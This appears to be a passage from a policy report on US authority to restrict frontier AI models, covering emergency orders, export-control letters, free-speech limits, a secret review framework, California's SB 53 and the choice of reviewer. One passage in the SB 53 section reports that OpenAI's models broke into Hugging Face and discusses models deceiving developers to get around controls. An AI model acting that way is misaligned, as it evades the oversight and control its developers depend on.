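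The bill makes its deadlines hard to evade. The Secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in effect, and could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. If the Secretary let the deadline pass, the restriction would end. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, so an order would last until the department or a court ended it.

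The remedy should be the least restrictive one that deals with the danger. Rasser proposes a ladder:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the model and monitors its use.
- If the model gives moderate help to people misusing it, the developer narrows access and keeps better logs.
- If it has a high-risk ability and users can get past the safeguards, officials restrict access until the developer fixes them.
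- For an acute threat to national security, officials issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order aimed at particular users, uses or missing safeguards, but would not require the Secretary to choose one.

Sexton asks that decisions be as reversible as possible. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to lift an order once the developer met the order's stated conditions or the imminent risk had passed, and to answer within 14 days any request to lift it.

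Court review is the usual check on all of these decisions, but security laws often restrict it. Takiguchi (2026) argues that courts should be able to review the merits of a president's decision to block a foreign investment deal, which the law now bars them from doing. The FRONTIER Act would allow limited review. Federal courts in Washington could review a final order on an expedited schedule, but until a final order replaced a provisional one, they could hear only claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but its request to the department would not suspend the order.

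The Center for American Progress also suggests that Congress might be able to override any restriction on a model, whichever law the president used to impose it. But the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. If the president did so, the override would need two-thirds of both chambers. A rule that ended an order after a fixed time unless Congress voted to extend it would be a stronger check, because the president could not keep the restriction by vetoing a bill.

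| Proposal | What justifies an order | How long it lasts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | A credible, acute threat, independently validated | Review in 72 hours, then written determination within 30 days | Courts |
| Center for American Progress | No threshold given | Temporary, no number given | Courts, possibly Congress |
| Third Way | The model fails its safety review | Limited, no number given | No procedure given |
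| Atlantic Council | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | An appeal, with evidence sent to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | A department hearing, then courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | No limit | The department, then an appeals court |

Among the four proposals from outside Congress, Rasser's has the most complete procedure. It would give a new agency, built on CAISI, 30 days for an ordinary review before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against results it already held, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Rasser relies partly on fixed terms to protect the agency's leaders from political pressure. But in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in late June, the Supreme Court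 ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of agencies like this one at will. Deadlines and written findings would still constrain the agency, but a president could dismiss its leaders over an unwelcome decision.

Third Way gives reviewers the broadest role, because they would have to judge whether each covered model was safe to release. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to make that judgment. Under the Act, private auditors would report an imminent danger to the Secretary, who would decide what to do. Sexton thinks this would cause delay and invite political influence. Requiring a judgment on every model would prevent officials from ignoring a problem, but it would also let them hold up every launch.

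The Center for American Progress has the least detailed proposal, but it covers a gap in the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Act's emergency procedure as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as a smaller risk or foreign access to the model, could still try to use export controls, and the Center's safeguards would apply to those too.

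### The June 12 letter under these limits

Several of the proposed limits would have changed how the Fable 5 shutdown began, but the time limits would not have shortened it, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would have run until July 12, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have lasted until July 27.

A threshold would have mattered more. The government probably could not have acted under the AI Kill Switch Act, because Amazon's researchers had found a weakness and nobody had reported an incident. If Fable 5 was large enough to fall under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to connect the jailbreak to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Anthropic described a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which would fall far short of that threshold. But Rozenshtein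 reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic's best argument was that other models could find the same flaws, and the bill's wording supports it only in part. The definition covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favors Anthropic. But it separately exempts information that people can get "from a source other than a foundation model", so officials could argue that rival AI models' abilities don't count. Congress would need to settle this, because developers will often defend a new model by comparing it with those already on the market.

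Lutnick could still have shut the models down that Friday, since a provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment. But he would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and tell Congress within three days. He would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. The Atlantic Council quotes an unnamed White House official who told Politico that the controls came after "begging them for hours to work with us". It also cites reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

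Written reasons would have made clear what the government was worried about. According to Tech Policy Press, one single-source report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. A better classifier might fix a jailbreak, but it would do little to stop a spy who already had access.

Rasser's procedure would probably have made the most practical difference. The agency would have had until Monday, June 15, to check Amazon's claim. If it had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, the remedy would have been a patch and monitoring, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. If it had agreed with Sacks, it could have restricted the model while Anthropic built the new classifier.

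The limits would also have weakened the government's bargaining position. When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on future models. Under the FRONTIER Act, he would have had to lift the order once Fable 5 no longer posed an imminent risk, whether or not Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future models.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export-control law normally applies when someone sends goods, software or technical information abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls.

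The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

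Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter, whose text Bloomberg published on June 16. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China and Russia, but it identified no such use and restricted people from everywhere. The department also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology counts as a release only if it reveals the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

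The government's best reply is that a foreign company could distill a model by training a rival on its answers. The essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable version. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the rules on deemed exports exclude object code anyway. The comparison helps Anthropic, although distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a program.

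Rozenshtein considers the government's position plausible on its face. A model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. But that theory supports an order against dangerous answers better than one against all use, and the published letter targeted the models as a whole. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered remote access.

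A company that wants to test these arguments in court faces another obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. The company has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable.

### Film censors, encryption and free speech

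The First Amendment could limit even a power that Congress clearly granted. Maryland once required theater owners to submit films to state censors before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down this procedure after an owner showed a film without submitting it. The Court held that censors must bear the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect a film. They must either approve it or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot reject whatever they dislike.

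The June letter would fail this test if using or offering a model counts as protected speech, because Anthropic had no published standard, deadline or prompt court hearing. The FRONTIER Act does better, but it keeps most challenges out of court for up to 45 days. After that, judges could set an order aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government.

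The closest precedent on software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export license. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him 2–1. It found that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, and that the licensing rules lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review. It expressed no opinion on object code.

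That September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a new ruling on the question. Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. The EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, says its encryption cases helped establish that "code is speech" and that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Other appeals courts have since agreed that the First Amendment protects code, but have also let governments regulate what code does.

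Mark and Scher argue that government approval of AI models could survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read. It probably also protects the text a person produces with a model, as an extension of that person's speech.

Even if a court found that requiring approval restricted speech, Mark and Scher think it could accept a procedure with *Freedman*'s safeguards. Judges might see a safety test as a rule about what a model does, not which opinions it expresses, and apply a moderate standard of review. If they saw it as a restriction on content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely here on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme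 Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

The comparison to *Holder* is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. The ban in that case concerned help to named terrorist groups, while an order against a frontier model cuts off millions of people who have done nothing wrong. A rule that only barred a model from helping with weapons would be much easier to defend than one that blocked the whole model. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that safety training can change a model's political slant, so a rule about dangerous conduct could also affect the opinions a model expresses.

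Preston Byrne, a critic of restrictions whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a person using a language model is both speaker and listener, so rules on that use regulate expression. Mowshowitz doubts that courts will accept this argument, because governments already regulate many things that resemble speech as much as AI models do.

### The lawsuits of 2026

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose to work with the government rather than challenge the June controls in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

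Legion argued that no statute authorized the directive. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question. A suit over the next emergency order could also end without a ruling, because a company that gets its product back has little reason to keep suing.

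Anthropic did go to court over its other dispute with the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026).

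In a separate case on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under another statute. The court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Both designations concerned the use of Anthropic's products in government work, so neither court had to decide whether officials may keep a model from the public.

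## What has to be made public

Limits on officials' power do little good if nobody outside the government can see whether officials keep to them. The US government published the executive order on pre-release review but not the framework that puts it into practice. It also never published its reasons for shutting down Fable 5 or for letting it return. The case for secrecy is strong for test questions but much weaker for a deadline or a list of required documents, so the government should weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for each kind of information.

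### Who would disclose what

Publishing the government's rules on coverage, submissions and deadlines mainly makes review predictable. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to stay below it, but developers can also infer a secret threshold. Each time a developer asks whether an unfinished model is covered, the answer narrows the range where the threshold could be. On a 100-point scale, six well-chosen questions would locate it to within two points, provided the developer's own hacking tests gave roughly the same scores as the government's. A large developer that asks about many versions could therefore work out much of what the government withholds from everyone else.

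Publishing test results helps defenders prepare and lets the public judge a model without relying on its developer. The risk depends on how much detail is published. The UK's AI Security Institute reported how often Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, but published nothing an attacker could copy. Describing an unpatched flaw would be dangerous, so testers should withhold the description until users have installed the patch. Publishing only scores is less risky, although thieves can use them to identify the model most worth stealing, and a developer can advertise a good score as proof of safety.

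Outsiders can't check for equal treatment without seeing the government's decisions and the reasons for them. But publishing the reasons can expose intelligence sources. If officials really feared in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, an immediate announcement could have warned the group. Most of that risk would disappear after a few months, so it supports delaying publication but not permanent secrecy.

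A public list of trusted partners shows who got a head start. It also shows thieves which organizations have access to an unreleased model, and it may reveal a developer's customers to its competitors. In April, Anthropic named its launch partners for Mythos Preview despite these risks. Where the risks are serious, the government could still publish the number of partners and their sectors.

Developers can also disclose their own safety practices, which helps officials and outside researchers. But a company that explained exactly what triggers its classifiers would help users avoid them, and some of its methods are trade secrets.

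| Disclosure | Main aim | What it could cost | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's rules | Predictability | Developers may train a model to score just below the threshold | Test questions, the exact threshold |
| Test results | Public trust, time for defenders | Help to attackers, misleading advertisements | Exploits and unpatched flaws |
| Decisions and reasons | Equal treatment | Exposure of intelligence sources or a working jailbreak | Those details, for a fixed time |
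| Trusted partners | Equal treatment | Targets for thieves, loss of confidential customer lists | Names, but not numbers and sectors |
| Developers' safety practices | Informing the government, public trust | Loss of trade secrets, help in evading safeguards | Technical details, if the developer marks what it has removed |

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold for coverage is classified too. Lawyers for the nonprofit Protect Democracy argue in Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues' *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. On either reading, the order does not classify the voluntary framework.

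The White House decided not to publish the framework. On August 3, an official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This explains why officials thought they could withhold the text, but not what harm publishing it would do. The next day, officials told the companies at the White House briefing that the text would stay private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that they also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

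Accounts of who had seen the text differ. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but on the morning of the briefing Semafor wrote that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both reports could be true if the three had read an early draft but not the final version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those attending, along with "a variety of smaller companies" that it does not name. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, so most developers were evidently absent even though some small companies attended.

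People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release the text, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, according to Stan.

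In October, two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials about the industry's influence on the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The order calls for consulting developers, which is sensible because they know what testers will need. But when the companies under review comment on a draft that nobody else can read, outsiders cannot tell whether those comments corrected mistakes or weakened the rules.

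### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program, and it sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies may release.

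The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, 84 days after the request, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which describes the index, reports that the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and released none of them, even in part. They are:

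- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24;
- 28 emails and letters, totaling 46 pages, that told developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

By October, the government was giving more reasons for withholding than it had in August. It cited three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption that protects internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications. It wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

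That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either officials classified some of the framework later or the official was wrong to imply that it was unclassified. The 2015 law protects threat information that companies share with the government, and rules written by officials don't seem to fit that description. The protection for deliberation normally covers advice given before a decision, not the policy an agency has adopted. Presidential communications can stay private even after a decision, but the government has already shown this document to several companies.

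The framework may contain a few sensitive lines, such as a threshold or a description of a secure facility. The Act requires agencies to remove such lines and release the rest if they can reasonably separate the two. The government says it cannot separate out even one sentence for release. A judge could read the seven pages privately and decide, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions. The text was still secret in early November, and there is no sign that officials had released it by early December.

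The case for withholding the partner emails is stronger. The government says it chose the partners from confidential customer lists submitted by developers, which companies have an ordinary commercial interest in protecting. But if officials start from a developer's customers, a hospital or software maker that is not already a customer may have no way onto the list, even if it could repair a lot.

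The draft order matters because the government identified it as the record covering the program's legal basis, although officials wrote it before the framework existed. Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the authority for the framework itself, and the index lists no later record on that subject.

### What secrecy does to smaller companies

Developers that have read the framework can build a secure test environment, plan around the limits on their own staff and decide what to submit, while others cannot be sure whether their next model is covered and may discover a requirement only when they are nearly ready to launch. Semafor reported a related worry that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. If so, officials would see models mainly from the developers they already know, and secrecy would weaken the review as well as competition.

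Few small companies build closed frontier models, so the direct effect on developers may be modest for now. Companies that work with open weights spoke to Nolan only anonymously. The most detailed accounts on the record come from small businesses that build products on other companies' models. Protect Democracy submitted these accounts as evidence for its case, so they are one-sided, but their authors swore to them under penalty of perjury and were not paid.

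In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026), the head of Legion LegalTech, the legal-software company that sued over the June shutdown, recalls discovering while he was working that Fable 5 was gone. Two of his engineers were using it, and he had four large projects under way. Switching to another model sets development back by weeks, because the company tunes its software to each model's behavior. He must now decide whether to take engineers off the product to build backups in case another model disappears. His other developers are in Canada, and the June order barred all foreign nationals, so he doesn't know whether he can safely keep hiring there.

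Rothrock does not object to careful review. "A business can plan around rules it can see, however strict they may be," he writes. He filed several records requests about the export controls in mid-June, and the first agency to answer took 58 days to tell him that it would not expedite his request. That is more than a third of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

Tom Chavez, an investor whose firm super{set} founds and funds AI startups, makes a similar point about capital in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026). He says he ran data companies when strict privacy laws arrived in Europe and the United States. Those laws were expensive to follow, but anyone could read them, and entrepreneurs started companies to help others comply, which they could not have done if the requirements had been secret. He adds that startups lack the government-relations staff who might get them a briefing, so secret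 rules favor established companies even if the rules are fair.

Publishing the framework would not solve all of these problems. Rothrock's customers ask whether the government can shut a model off overnight. The Commerce Department did that in June using export controls, not the executive order. Rothrock could therefore read all seven pages and still not know when officials would use those controls again. He would also need the government's reasons for using them in June and for stopping, which would require a different kind of disclosure.

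Keeping federal rules secret also makes it harder for state lawmakers to write their own. In August, California's legislature was considering SB 813, a voluntary scheme under which private organizations would evaluate AI systems. In Becker (2026), *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, a Democratic state senator explains that legislators could not decide whether to copy, supplement or depart from the federal rules because none of them was allowed to read them. California had published every version of its bill. When consumer advocates objected to a liability provision, legislators removed it in public and the advocates dropped their opposition. A voluntary AI standard can evidently be drafted in public, though SB 813 did not have to protect a classified test.

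### What California requires of developers

Information about a model can also come from sources other than the government. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill stricter than the later SB 53, and called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group, then recommended a "trust but verify" approach. This led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

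Its main duties fall on frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this threshold as sparing smaller companies. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what level of ability triggers extra safeguards, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they handle risks from using those models internally. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

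The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

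Other information goes only to the state. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

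California's law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but the law may not have required it to, because nobody was reported hurt. A report would have been required only on another ground, such as the models deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. Even deception would not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it, or if it did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

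Reporting to federal officials could fill part of this gap. In October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the public would still depend on the task force to share what it learned.

### The law's first year

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53, on November 10, 2026, about ten months after the law's duties took effect. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the law is a critical first step but should not be the last. Dangers that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

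The study describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the basis for them, while public bodies check their claims.

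The Carnegie paper finds the checking underdeveloped. It recommends that California strengthen the institutions that evaluate models, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. This last recommendation fits the gap in the definition. Much depends on choices the state is still making, such as how detailed a company's safety framework must be and which incident reports officials examine first. Since the paper was written, one contributor has gone to work for Anthropic and another for the California office that receives the reports.

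Other assessments of the law vary with what their authors want from it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the act with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's modest scope is its strength, because companies can experiment while the state collects the data it needs.

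### Whether disclosure can replace testing

A developer with a weak test of its model's hacking ability could truthfully report that it found nothing alarming, and SB 53 gives the state no right to run a better test. Developers also choose their own thresholds, so two of them could publish the same result and reach opposite conclusions about whether release was safe. The law lets developers publish their reports on the day of release, which may leave defenders no time to prepare.

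More than a dozen advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), made a related argument in a letter to the Senate in September. They accept that voluntary transparency has improved but say it covers only what companies allow. They want binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. SB 53 goes beyond voluntary transparency by imposing duties and fines, but a developer still produces most of the evidence.

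Disclosure covers some things that a month of testing cannot. A tester who receives a finished model learns little about how the company used the model during development or how well it protects the weights. The executive order's benchmark covers only hacking, while California's reports must also address biological weapons and loss of control. Published claims also give testers something specific to check. If a developer reports that its classifier stops 99% of attacks and a government team succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the two figures together are more informative than either alone.

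Required disclosure therefore supports government testing but cannot replace it when the goal is to give defenders time or keep a dangerous model off the market. Disclosure comes closer to being enough when the goal is to inform the government about a company's practices, and it costs the state much less than testing.

### Could an outsider compare two models?

One way to judge whether a government has published enough is to ask whether an outsider could tell if officials had treated two similar models alike. This test is useful because secrecy damages equal treatment more directly than it damages any other aim, and because answering the question requires information about the rules, the results and the decisions together.

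The events of June fail this test. Rothrock points out that the ability that reportedly worried officials remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that officials never published their criteria for restoring Mythos 5 to some organizations before others. He allows that the withheld records might show a fair process, but objects that outsiders can't distinguish it from an arbitrary one.

Suppose two models reach the same broad level on the government's hacking benchmark, but one leaves review after 9 days and the other after 45. If the public record shows that testers found a universal jailbreak in the second model and its developer needed 36 days to fix it, outsiders can check that explanation against the published rules and the next case. If the record lists only a national security concern, they can't tell whether the delay was due to a real danger or a quarrel with the White House.

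For each model it reviewed, the government could pass the test by publishing a page with:

- the dates on which the review began and ended;
- the model's broad level of ability and whether its safeguards met the standard;
- any request or order to delay or limit the release, and its legal basis;
- the number of trusted partners in each sector and the date they got access;
- the reason for the decision, stated closely enough to compare with the rules.

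None of this would reveal a test question, an exact score, a customer's name or a working exploit. If even a summary would be dangerous, officials could delay its publication for a fixed period. In the meantime, an auditor with a security clearance could confirm that the summary matched the full file.

Some comparisons would remain uncertain. Test scores vary by chance, so two nearly equal models can fall on different sides of a threshold. Only a few companies build such models, so there are few cases to compare. A government could also apply a bad rule consistently, but publishing the rule would at least let people argue about it.

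Officials seem to have some of this information already. The 28 withheld emails and letters to developers run from June 25 to September 17 and identify the partners cleared to use a covered model. The government could remove the partners' names and publish the dates, the models and how many partners were cleared for each model. That would let outsiders check, for the first time, whether one developer's partners waited longer than another's.

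## Who should review, and whether to review models or companies

A published record lets outsiders check a reviewer's decisions, but few of them could repeat the tests, so they still have to trust whoever ran them. A trustworthy reviewer needs five things. It needs enough expertise to find what a skilled attacker would find. It needs access to the government's secret intelligence about adversaries and to the developer's confidential data. It has to work fast enough to keep up with new models. It should be independent enough of politicians that they cannot use a review to reward or punish a company, and independent enough of developers that it can tell them bad news.

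No candidate has all five, partly because some of them conflict. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a company that makes them, as Collin Burns had before his four days as CAISI's director. Intelligence about adversaries comes from agencies that answer to the president, so a reviewer that relies on it will find it hard to stay independent of the White House.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Access to secrets | Speed | Distance from politicians | Distance from developers |
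|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong, but few staff | Good, through other agencies | Limited by staff | Little | Fair, though it depends on their cooperation |
| NSA | Strong on hacking, weaker on other dangers | Best for intelligence | Probably good for automated tests | Little | Good |
| New federal agency | Has to be built | Good once staff have clearances | Slow to set up | Little, after a Supreme Court ruling in June | Depends on hiring and funding |
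| Federally funded research centers | Strong on security | Good | Adds a step to the process | Some, though the Pentagon funds them | Good |
| Private auditors | Could be strong, since they can pay more | Good for company data, poor for intelligence | Could be good | More, though officials license them | Little if developers pay them |

### CAISI's ties to the White House

Sexton calls CAISI an obvious choice if the government makes release decisions itself, because it already tests models and could use classified information more easily than a private company could. But the White House could interfere with a release decision made inside the executive branch.

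On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Secretary Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center, which would have been around the time the White House removed Burns. Their offices had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, so the plan would put senior testing officials under the same offices that request restrictions.

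Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, November 8, 2026). The former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, said the arrangement was informal and recent. Critics told the AP they feared the administration might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

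The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership. In October, a White House official had told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

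That is a fair reason for a reporting line, because an alarming test result is useless unless it reaches someone who can act on it. But the same people could also change the result. No one has reported that they have, but outsiders would struggle to notice because the center has stopped publishing its research. The center is also poorly placed to resist such changes, because Burns's successor resigned after a few months and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. One simple protection would be to send each finished test report to Congress and the White House at the same time, so that there would be a record of the original if anyone later changed it.

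### The NSA and the research centers that could check it

The NSA has more experience of hacking than any other candidate, and it knows what foreign governments can do. But it also collects software flaws for its own spying, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about some of the flaws a model finds. It once kept quiet about a flaw in Windows for years while using it to spy. Thieves stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw and published it in 2017, and the WannaCry attackers then used it to disable computers in British hospitals. A reviewer whose job is to help defenders should not have this conflict of interest.

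The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with agencies whose staff have security clearances, but add an outside assessor. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centers to check the standards and the evaluations. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. In FedRAMP, assessors examine the service and officials decide whether to authorize it.

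These centers depend on the Pentagon for money, not on developers. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a center that contradicted the NSA's director would be contradicting its own sponsor. Outsiders might doubt the assessor's neutrality in a case involving Anthropic, which has been in a long dispute with the Pentagon. Funding from a second department, or a duty to give Congress any dissenting assessment, would make the check more convincing.

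The Energy Department could also review models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senator Hawley's bill, which would make testing there compulsory, also has a Democratic sponsor, Richard Blumenthal. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to secret work, which would help with dangers other than hacking. But the president can fire the Energy Secretary, just as he can fire Lutnick.

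### Why Congress can no longer easily create an independent regulator

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator from the president was to put a commission in charge, give its members fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

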